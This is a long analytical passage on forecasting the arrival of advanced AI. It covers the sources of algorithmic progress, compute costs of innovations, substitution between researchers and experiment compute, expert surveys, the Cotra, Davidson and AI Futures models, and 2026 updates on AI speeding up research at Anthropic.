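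The other gain that grew with scale came from a new rule for dividing computation between model size and training text. Under a rule published in 2020, a developer with ten times as much computation would make the model 5.4 times as large and train it on 1.9 times as much text. The Chinchilla rule, from 2022, multiplies both by about 3.2. The difference between the two rules' results is small for small models and grows with model size.

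Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model of 2023. They calculated each share from the logarithms of the gains because the gains multiply.

| Source of the gain, 2012–2023 | Factor | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Better balance of model size and data | 3.7 | 16% |
| All other changes | 2.6 | 12% |
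| Total | about 3,360 | 100% |

On this account, two ideas produced 88% of the gain, and many small improvements produced the rest. The podcast's experiment started from a transformer in 2019, so its 3.7-fold gain from recipes covers only the years after the largest idea was introduced. This makes its result easier to reconcile with the account.

The exact factors are much less certain than the pattern. All the final experiments took three days on eight older GPUs, and the largest transformer had 29 million parameters, so the extrapolation covers at least four orders of magnitude. Changing the gap between the two exponents by up to 25% moves the total from 3,360 to anywhere between 485 and 35,860, even if the curves still match the measurements at 10^16 FLOP. The two large ideas account for most of the gain throughout that range. Researchers also spent years learning how to scale transformers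 and hardly any time on scaling LSTMs, so better settings for LSTMs could shrink the gap.

If the pattern is right, added groups that are too small to run large trials would gain little from the best ideas, because at 10^16 FLOP the whole decade's progress comes to perhaps 20-fold. They might also fail to recognise those ideas. Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility of a method that does worse than its rivals in small trials and better in large ones. But even a very small experiment would have favoured the transformer, because the fitted curves for the two designs cross at roughly 10^13 FLOP, far below any useful trial.

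### What individual innovations cost

The computation used to develop an idea is easier to measure than the idea's value. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 innovations used to pre-train two open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, it adds up the computation used in the experiments that the original paper reported.

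The transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP. One H100 running at a quarter of its top speed could do that much computation in 45 hours, for about $90. Even if the unreported trials used a hundred times as much, the cost today would be $9,000. Multi-token prediction, a much less important idea in which a model learns to predict several words ahead, took 3.85 × 10^23 FLOP, almost ten thousand times as much as the transformer. An idea's importance is evidently a poor predictor of how much computation its discovery takes.

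Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible amount of compute, mostly because they perform the same mathematics faster and need no full training run to test. Some of the nine still required thousands of chips for a short time. Barnett found that a developer could have made about half of the innovations with only the compute used to train GPT-2, and about half with only eight H100s. This is the best evidence for adding groups without adding much compute, because a group with one good machine could have made many of the advances that the leading models rely on.

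However, the computation used to develop an innovation grew 2.5-fold a year, excluding the negligible cases, while the computation a dollar buys grew about 1.3-fold. The cost of a typical innovation therefore almost doubles each year, and a group with a fixed budget falls behind. It is unclear how far behind, because Barnett measured the computation researchers used rather than the amount they needed, and people with plenty of chips have little reason to stop an experiment early. His totals also leave out unpublished failures, earlier work that an idea builds on, and later papers that confirmed it at full scale.

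### Whether researchers and compute can replace each other

Suppose a funder doubles the number of research groups without adding chips, so each group has half as many. A group might make up for this by choosing its experiments more carefully, or it might spend its time waiting for results. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, more of one input can largely make up for a shortage of the other, but if it is below 1, the scarcer input eventually limits progress.

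In the standard formula, research effort F depends on compute K and labour L:

F = (γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The weight γ sets the importance of compute. The table shows how research effort changes when one input grows and the other stays fixed, if the two start out equally important.

| σ | Ten times one input | A hundred times one input | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6 times the effort | 35 times | none |
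| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | none |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded to changes in the price of computing relative to wages between 2014 and 2024. When computing becomes relatively cheaper, a company that can easily replace people with machines will buy much more computing per employee, while one that needs both in fixed proportions will hardly change the mix.

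The first model uses total research compute and gives σ = 2.58. By this estimate, when wages double relative to the price of computing, a company uses six times as much research compute per person. The second model assumes that experiments must be nearly as large as the best current models to be informative. It therefore measures compute by the number of such experiments a company can run, which is its research compute divided by the compute for training its models. This gives σ = −0.10. The theory does not allow a negative value, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that researchers and large experiments cannot replace each other at all.

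The two economic models give different results because the leading AI models grew so fast. The price of a FLOP fell steeply relative to wages, but the price of a nearly full-size experiment rose faster than wages. Over the same period, companies spent a growing share of their money on computing. In the first model, which uses the price of a FLOP, they appear to have switched to the cheaper input, whereas in the second they appear to have had to keep paying for an input that was getting more expensive.

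In the example of thirty independent groups, the wait for 90% confidence was 3.8 years. If ten times as many researchers share the same machines, the wait falls to about ten months under the first estimate, provided they don't duplicate one another's work. With σ = 0, it stays at 3.8 years. Ten times as much experiment compute with the same researchers has the same effects, but in the second model the extra compute allows more experiments only if the leading models do not grow too. If they also need ten times as much compute to train, a company can run exactly as many nearly full-size experiments as before, and having ten times as many researchers as well would not help.

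Neither estimate is strong enough to justify choosing one plan over the other. The data include only 27 observations, one for each company and year. The headcounts include sales and office staff, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. The weakest number is research compute, which Whitfill and Wu set at one third of training compute for every company in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption keeps the number of nearly full-size experiments constant, so one of the second model's two inputs has no real variation. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this model's estimate could be badly wrong.

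The developers' records suggest that the ratio of development to final runs changes over time. For the OLMo models, it rose from 0.7 to 4.6 between one series and the next. The one-third figure also measures something different from the shares in Denain and Wu's table, because most of what OpenAI called training in 2024 did not go into the final run of a released model. A constant error of this kind would not harm the estimates, but a ratio that changes over time could alter both of them.

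Other evidence is mixed. Full-size trials had an advantage in Gundlach and colleagues' results, which favours the second model. Epoch AI's quotation from Alex Paino, who worked on the pre-training of GPT-4.5, also supports that model: he said many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." However, Meta's agents found more improvements with many small trials than with a few full ones, and half of Barnett's innovations needed little computation. The value of σ probably depends on the kind of work. Methods that perform the same mathematics faster take ingenuity and a brief test, while a new architecture has to be tested at scale.

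Later research has not settled the question, and in September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues still described the evidence as inconclusive. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a model published the following month, notes that experiment compute could be a strong complement to research labour but leaves the resulting bottleneck out of its calculations. Historical data offer little help because the leading companies have increased research staff and compute together, and hardly anyone has tried increasing only one. Their staff grew two- to threefold a year in the early 2020s, and the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year.

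Cunningham and colleagues suggest running the experiment deliberately. A company could give its teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and computing, then compare their progress. Using AI agents in place of the staff would cost less. The cheapest option would be to ask research managers how much faster they would move with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. AI agents also blur the distinction between staff and compute, since a company can now use the same chips to run experiments or to run AI researchers that design them. If agents become good enough, a company that adds compute without hiring people will still be able to add research labour.

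### What the records leave out

To calculate a success rate per trial, a forecaster needs the number of trials and the number of successes, but laboratory records usually give only one of them. The OLMo accounts include failed runs in their totals, but they don't show how many distinct ideas the 813 runs tested or how many of those ideas helped. Barnett's list contains only ideas that worked well enough for two leading developers to adopt, and nobody knows how many others failed. If a company abandons a project after a year, there is no paper, and the only trace may be an unexplained part of the company's computing bill.

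AI companies keep the most useful numbers private. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much computing laboratories use to run AI models for their own research, and no reliable series for total research spending. Few developers have published the training compute of their models since 2024, which has made the rate of algorithmic progress harder to estimate. The open information comes from a nonprofit and two smaller Chinese companies, which may not be typical of the largest laboratories.

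A smooth trend can also be mistaken for a steady supply of new ideas. Gundlach and colleagues describe a series of modern transformers that differ only in how much computation their developers use. The series becomes 63% more efficient every year when compared with an LSTM, because the transformer's advantage grows with scale, but it does not improve at all when compared with an ordinary transformer. Measurements against the older baseline could therefore show a decade of exponential growth without any new ideas.

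The trend may also depend on growing effort. In Cunningham and colleagues' rough calibration, research inputs and efficiency both triple each year. The simplest model that fits those figures has efficiency proportional to all the research effort so far. Under this model, if inputs stopped growing, efficiency would improve 2.1-fold in the first year, 1.5-fold in the second and 1.3-fold in the third. A forecaster who expects efficiency to keep tripling with a fixed number of groups and machines is therefore assuming that ideas will become easier to find.

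Counting only the large ideas better reflects the uncertainty about T(idea). Gundlach and colleagues' account includes two from 2012 to 2023, or one every five and a half years. If such ideas arrive at random at a constant rate, a count of two gives a 95% confidence interval of a year and a half to 45 years for the average gap between them.

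## Expert surveys and forecasting models

The record of past progress contains only two large ideas to count, so estimates based on it require a lot of judgement. Some forecasters have asked AI researchers what they expect. Others have built models to estimate a date from assumptions about computing and research effort, and several of these models are now old enough to compare with what has happened since.

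### What researchers expect

In 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, published a survey with 475 respondents. Of these, 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

Taken at face value, the answers show that most respondents thought part of the remaining problem was conceptual, but not how large a part. One respondent may have been thinking of a new principle of learning that could take decades to find, and another of a memory component that a good team could add in a year. The phrase "current approaches" is also ambiguous. Reasoning models were about six months old when the results appeared, and a respondent could have counted them either as more scaling or as something new.

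AI Impacts has asked researchers how much slower the past decade's progress would have been with only half as much of some input, such as research effort or progress in algorithms. This question seems more relevant, but even precise answers would not show how much of the progress came from ideas and how much from engineering. If new algorithms and faster computers are each of little use without the other, halving either one could remove nearly half the progress. Their shares would then add up to almost all of it, leaving almost nothing for data. Computing and research effort also grew together over the decade, so respondents have to imagine what would have happened if one had grown less.

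Dates are also hard to interpret. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) quotes two medians from a 2023 survey of AI academics. The median was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task without help, and 2116 for the full automation of all human occupations. A machine that fits the first description could do nearly any job, so the 69-year difference is hard to explain except as an effect of the wording. The answers also changed a lot depending on whether the survey asked for the probability by a given year or the year for a given probability. In December 2025, by contrast, a combination of forecasting markets gave even odds of AGI by 2030, and some people at Anthropic and OpenAI were talking about 2027 and 2028.

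### Cotra's model counts one training run

Cotra's 2020 report, which includes the evolution anchor, approached the question of when AI will arrive by estimating how many FLOP it would take to train. Most of her anchors start from the human brain's computation. They differ in how long a system must act before it learns whether it did well, from seconds to years. Each training example takes more computation when the activity is longer.

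The other half of the forecast is the growth of effective compute, which is the amount of computation multiplied by the efficiency of the methods that use it. If efficiency doubles, the same chips count for twice as much. The wait is then

years = log(required compute / available compute) / log(yearly growth)

Training GPT-3 took about 10^23 FLOP, and *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* puts the remaining gap at roughly twelve orders of magnitude. If compute grows 3.6-fold a year, closing that gap would take about 22 years.

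This formula has no term for failed trials. Cotra assumed a serious effort to design the system, but the requirement covers only the computation for training it. She treated later design improvements as algorithmic progress, which she divided into "relatively incremental and steady progress" and "breakthrough" progress that turns an impossible task into a "broadly feasible" one. This division is close to the distinction between T(search) and T(idea).

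She started her estimate of incremental progress from the image-recognition study in which the required computation halved every 16 months. She also considered a 2013 review of six other fields, which her colleague summarized as showing halving times between 13 and 36 months. She chose a slower rate for transformative AI, reasoning that researchers can improve quickly on a narrow test with a clear score, but nobody can yet train a transformative system and measure whether a change reduced the computation required. Progress might also have to come separately in vision, language and movement.

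These were sensible reasons for caution, but the adjustment was a guess. She wrote, "I have done very little research into algorithmic progress trends." Her forecast corresponds to a 1.3-fold improvement a year, or a halving time of about 2.6 years, and its median date for transformative AI was around 2050.

### A trillion times more computing with the ideas of 2020

In a 2021 thought experiment, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the AI Futures Project, asked whether researchers in 2020 could have built transformative AI if they had suddenly received a trillion times more computation but no new ideas. He sketched several projects they might have tried, including enormous versions of AlphaStar and GPT-3, simulated evolution, and a simulated brain. If at least one of these would probably have succeeded, computation was most of what researchers lacked in 2020.

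Multiplying GPT-3's computation by a trillion gives 10^35 FLOP, which is about the upper end of the gap of twelve orders of magnitude. The thought experiment is therefore a way to consider whether Cotra's typical requirement is high enough. Anyone who thinks it is should expect the idea to be available already, or to follow quickly once the computing exists.

But the projects have unsolved problems of their own. The evolution anchor is 10^41 FLOP, so a simulation of evolution would have to use a million times less compute than that. Simulating a brain requires a sufficiently detailed scan, which more computers would not provide. A language model trained with a trillion times as much compute as GPT-3 would run out of human text, and someone would have to work out what else to train it on.

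Besides training a larger model, researchers could use part of the donated computing power to run billions of trials, each larger than GPT-3, and might find the missing ideas that way. Someone who expects them to succeed may therefore be betting on scale, search or both. Nobody can run the thought experiment, so it is better at revealing such disagreements than at settling them.

### How Davidson adds research effort

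Davidson's 2023 model keeps Cotra's method for estimating the required computation, but makes software efficiency depend on the people, AI systems and experiments used in research. By default, each doubling of accumulated research input produces 1.25 doublings of software efficiency. Efficiency multiplied by training computation gives effective compute, which determines what share of tasks AI can perform. As that share rises, AI does more of the research, and efficiency improves faster.

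Davidson's central estimate was that going from AI that can do 1% of tasks to AI that can do 20% takes two orders of magnitude more effective compute, and going from 20% to 100% takes another four. If effective compute grew 3.6-fold a year, the step from 20% to 100% would take about seven years. According to the summary on Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, Davidson expected this step to take about three years, because investment would rise and AI would help with the research.

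The model treats search better than Cotra's does, because it quantifies research effort and the return on it. But it doesn't represent individual trials that succeed or fail. Efficiency rises smoothly with research effort, as it would if thousands of small improvements averaged out. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88% of a decade's efficiency gain to two ideas, which suggests that the real curve could be much bumpier. The model also assumes that more effective compute always leads to more automation, so it doesn't allow for a task that stays impossible until somebody thinks of a new approach.

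### Twelve orders of magnitude, sooner than expected

In 2025 John Crox compared the assumptions of Cotra's and Davidson's models with data from Epoch AI. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports his finding that effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year, whereas Cotra and Davidson had expected about 3.6-fold. Their estimates for spending and the price of computation were close, but algorithmic progress was 3-fold a year instead of the 1.3-fold they had expected.

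Dividing out the algorithmic part leaves physical computation, which grew 3.6-fold rather than the 2.8-fold they expected. The table shows how correcting each part changes the time needed to cross twelve orders of magnitude from 2020.

| Growth rates used | Effective compute, yearly growth | Years to cross the gap | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| As Cotra and Davidson expected | 3.6-fold | 21.6 | 2042 |
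| Only physical computation corrected | 4.7-fold | 17.9 | 2038 |
| Only algorithmic progress corrected | 8.3-fold | 13.0 | 2033 |
| Both corrected | 10.7-fold | 11.7 | 2032 |

Algorithmic progress accounts for about three-quarters of the error in the growth rate, measured on a log scale. Correcting the figure for algorithmic progress alone brings the date forward by almost nine years. The choice of anchor mattered much less. Cotra's estimate barely changes if a forecaster keeps only the anchor based on a human brain that must plan over hours or days.

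Davidson's settings help to explain what went wrong. He set research input to grow by about 18% a year. With 1.25 doublings of efficiency for each doubling of input, that gives 1.18^1.25, or 1.23-fold progress a year. For 3-fold progress at the same return, input would have to grow 2.4-fold a year. Leading companies did increase their research staff two- to threefold a year in the early 2020s, so the model may have had roughly the right return on research but greatly underestimated how much research companies would do.

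Cotra's starting measure was another source of error. Matching AlexNet was easy by then, and progress on a task that researchers have already mastered can be ten times slower than on a hard one. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist had pointed out that this part of her forecast depended on a single paper about image classifiers. Marius Hobbhahn, of the safety organisation Apollo Research, had objected that she gave such quantities fixed values instead of ranges. With a range from 1.3-fold to 3-fold, even the simple calculation in the table would have given dates from 2033 to 2042.

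According to the retrospective, using Epoch AI's data in Davidson's model moves its forecast from 2043 to about 2030. (Other descriptions give 2040 as the original date.) The new growth rates alone move full automation from 2040 to late 2034. The rest of the shift comes from a judgement that AI systems in late 2024 could already do about 2.5% of AI research tasks, which lowers the required computation from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP. A more aggressive version, which assumes 10% and a smaller gap to full automation, puts full automation at the end of 2026, less than a month away.

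The comparison also tests only the part of Cotra's assumption about incremental progress. Existing methods improved faster than she expected. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a critic of her report, had expected the calculation to fail because people would discover a new paradigm, but no one has clearly done so. The chance of such a breakthrough remains as hard to estimate as it was in 2020.

### If every trial had to be full size

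Both models include only the compute for the final training run. If researchers must train thousands of full-size candidates before one works, the search multiplies the compute required. If each candidate has a 1 in 5,000 chance of working, a 90% chance of success takes 11,512 runs, which adds about four orders of magnitude. If the chance is one in a million, the search adds six orders of magnitude on average.

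Even these totals are less daunting than they sound, because effective compute grows exponentially. If it grows 10.7-fold a year, four orders of magnitude take about four years and six take nearly six years. At the 3.6-fold annual growth that Cotra and Davidson expected, four take about seven years and six take about eleven.

Developers avoid most of this by using small trials. The Allen Institute used 5.6 times as much computing for Olmo 3 in total as it used in the final runs, and Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI in 2024 implies a ratio of about ten. If computing grows 10.7-fold a year, those ratios correspond to delays of nine months and one year. For a familiar design, leaving out the trials was therefore a minor error compared with the error in algorithmic progress.

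That reply depends on scale transfer, which is less certain for a new kind of architecture. If the search needs full-size trials, the delay could be longer than calculated, because growth of 10.7-fold a year depends on companies continuing to increase their spending. If spending levels off halfway through the search, the remaining orders of magnitude will take much longer.

### Experiments and the skill of choosing them

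The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025. Its model comes closer than the others to representing p. As *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* explains, the model separates coding, which gets experiments running faster, from research taste, which is the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. It then calculates

research effort = research taste × experiment throughput

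Throughput combines coding labour with experiment compute. The model's central settings correspond to an elasticity of substitution of about 0.87, between the two values that Whitfill and Wu estimated. Each input also has diminishing returns, so ten times the experiment compute counts as 4.5 times as much. Ten times the coding labour counts as 3.2 times as much, which is the duplication penalty with λ = 0.5.

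The median researcher has a taste value of 1, and the best in a thousand has 3.7. If that factor applied directly to p, thirty independent groups of these top researchers would reach 90% confidence in about one year instead of 3.8. The comparison is loose, because taste also includes the ability to learn from failure, but it shows how much time a modest improvement in judgement could save.

In the model, AI replaces the researchers whose taste it surpasses. Its taste keeps improving as effective compute grows, but ideas become harder to find. If taste improves fast enough to outweigh this, each doubling of research speed takes less time than the last, even without more chips. That happened in 38% of the simulations that used the settings of Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters.

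The forecasters gave a 90% range of 2-fold to 201-fold for how much faster research would go with unlimited coding labour but the same experiment compute. At the low end, a company with perfect automated programmers would still spend most of its time waiting for experiments to finish.

Adding these bottlenecks made the December 2025 forecast later than the one behind *AI 2027*. With Lifland's middle settings, the date for superhuman coding became December 2031, about five years later than before. Counting experiment compute added roughly one year, and expecting less help from AI along the way added roughly two. The rest came from new parameter estimates and slower growth in computing and staff.

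The forecasts then moved earlier again. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder, an AI that a company would rather keep than its human programmers, from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had moved it to November 2027. Lifland's median was January 2030, with a 10% chance of arrival after October 2070.

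The August update also offered a simpler calculation. Let u be the factor by which AI speeds up coding. Kokotajlo estimated that u was 2, that u − 1 doubled every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to u = 20. The wait is

5 × log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) ≈ 21 months

which gives May 2028. His estimate of the present speed-up matters less than one might expect. An earlier experiment by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had measured a speed-up of between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought these figures too low. Starting from 1.2 delays the date by only a year. If u − 1 doubles every ten months instead of every five, the date moves to early 2030.

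That doubling time is hard to establish. Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested that u rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, but people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. This would have little effect on the estimated growth rate if the exaggeration stayed constant, but would make the estimate too high if the exaggeration grew with people's enthusiasm.

### The November 2026 update

From August to October 2026, METR examined whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It looked at internal performance data, computing, staffing and surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The main result, as summarised in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, and was confident that faster growth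 in training compute did not explain the acceleration.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They had expected AI to be less useful, or experiments to limit the speed-up more.

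They now all think that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. By this they mean AI that a company would prefer to a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also put the chance of AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. Several methods gave similar dates:

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
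|---|---|
| Extend the recent pace of progress without further acceleration | July or September 2027 |
| Extend employees' reports of how much AI speeds up their work | mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated | late 2027 |
| Extend the extra speed-up gained per point of a combined benchmark score | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the full model's simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November | February 2027 |

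The first row is important because it requires only that the recent pace continue, not an intelligence explosion. The last row is earlier because AI in those simulations can already, in September 2026, choose experiments about as well as a median researcher, and further automation then adds to the pace. The predicted date is later if the selected simulations must also match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May.

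Agreement among the methods is weaker evidence than the table suggests, since much of the data comes from one company. Lorica notes that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the investigators found most informative, so outsiders cannot check how the investigators weighed it.

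Selecting the simulations that match the observed speed-up may also mislead, because a model that gave that speed-up less than a 4% chance may have the wrong structure. If it does, the few matching runs are not necessarily good guides to what comes next. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the forecasting error but reached no strong conclusion.

Cotra's view has also changed markedly. In her 2020 report, she gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now consider typical. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) writes that a naive extrapolation with compounding acceleration implies superintelligence within a year. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

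In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) thinks the report is strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. Research has roughly doubled in speed without being stopped by a shortage of compute for experiments, which is evidence against the most severe bottlenecks. A shortage could still appear later. Progress might also depend on algorithms whose benefits only become clear at larger scales, in which case more AI researchers could not substitute for more compute.

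### A sceptical forecast

The sceptics accept the same acceleration but question its cause. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's doubled in late 2025. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread, the blogger who criticised Cotra's forecast argues that these may be the same event, reaching Anthropic a year after OpenAI. Each company's progress sped up once and was roughly steady before and after.

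If that is right, Anthropic's speed-up came largely from an idea about training rather than from AI doing the research, and there is little reason to expect it to double again. The argument weakens the first row of the November table less, because progress at the new pace would still lead to a superhuman AI researcher in the second half of 2027, if the extrapolation is sound.

Experiment compute is another candidate. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

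labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If AI makes researchers more productive, a company has good reason to buy more computing for their experiments. Doubling both labour and computing doubles progress, but doubling labour alone raises it only 1.46-fold. Once Tadepalli accounts for the extra computing, AI's share of the acceleration falls from 80% to less than half. On this view, the speed-up lasts only as long as the company keeps adding chips, so it resembles ordinary research, with its duplication and bottlenecks, more than an explosion.

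The technology writer Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares estimates of AI's abilities with its work inside OpenAI and Google. His measure is the length of task that AI can complete 80% of the time, based on how long the task would take a person. Estimates derived from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The original *AI 2027* scenario was more than 110 times too high for both companies.

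Task lengths have recently doubled about every four months, so a factor of 33 is five doublings, or 20 months, and a factor of 110 is a little over two years. If real work lagged behind benchmarks by a constant factor, a forecast for 2027 would become one for 2029. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal figure grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied, so the lag may be getting longer. Four months of data from one company cannot establish a trend, but METR's evidence that the pace has doubled is also limited, because it comes mainly from tasks with clear answers.

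Such doubts can move the date given by the August formula by more than three years. With a present speed-up of 1.2 and a doubling time of ten months, an automated coder arrives in early 2032 instead of May 2028. That date covers only coding, and research taste, a separate stage in the model, would have to follow.

The delay could be longer if an important idea is missing. In December 2025, Kokotajlo found it plausible that current systems are limited because they do not keep learning as they work and need far more data than people do. He thought companies might automate research without solving either problem, by training larger systems on longer tasks and letting many copies share what they learn. A sceptic expects those substitutes to fail on open-ended work, where the system has no quick score to check whether it is on the right track. In that case, benchmark scores could keep rising on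 schedule without bringing AGI any closer.

No trend predicts when the missing idea will be found. If it is as big an advance as the transformer, the elapsed-time rule gives even odds of finding it by 2035, and building a system with it would take more years. If several such ideas must be found one after another, the 2047 median from the academics' survey is no longer obviously too late.

The two forecasts differ most on what a superhuman AI researcher could do about this. Kokotajlo expects new paradigms to follow soon after AI automates research. If ideas then come ten times as fast, a median wait of nine years falls to eleven months. But if the automated researchers only test and improve familiar kinds of designs, T(search) falls sharply while the median wait stays at nine years.
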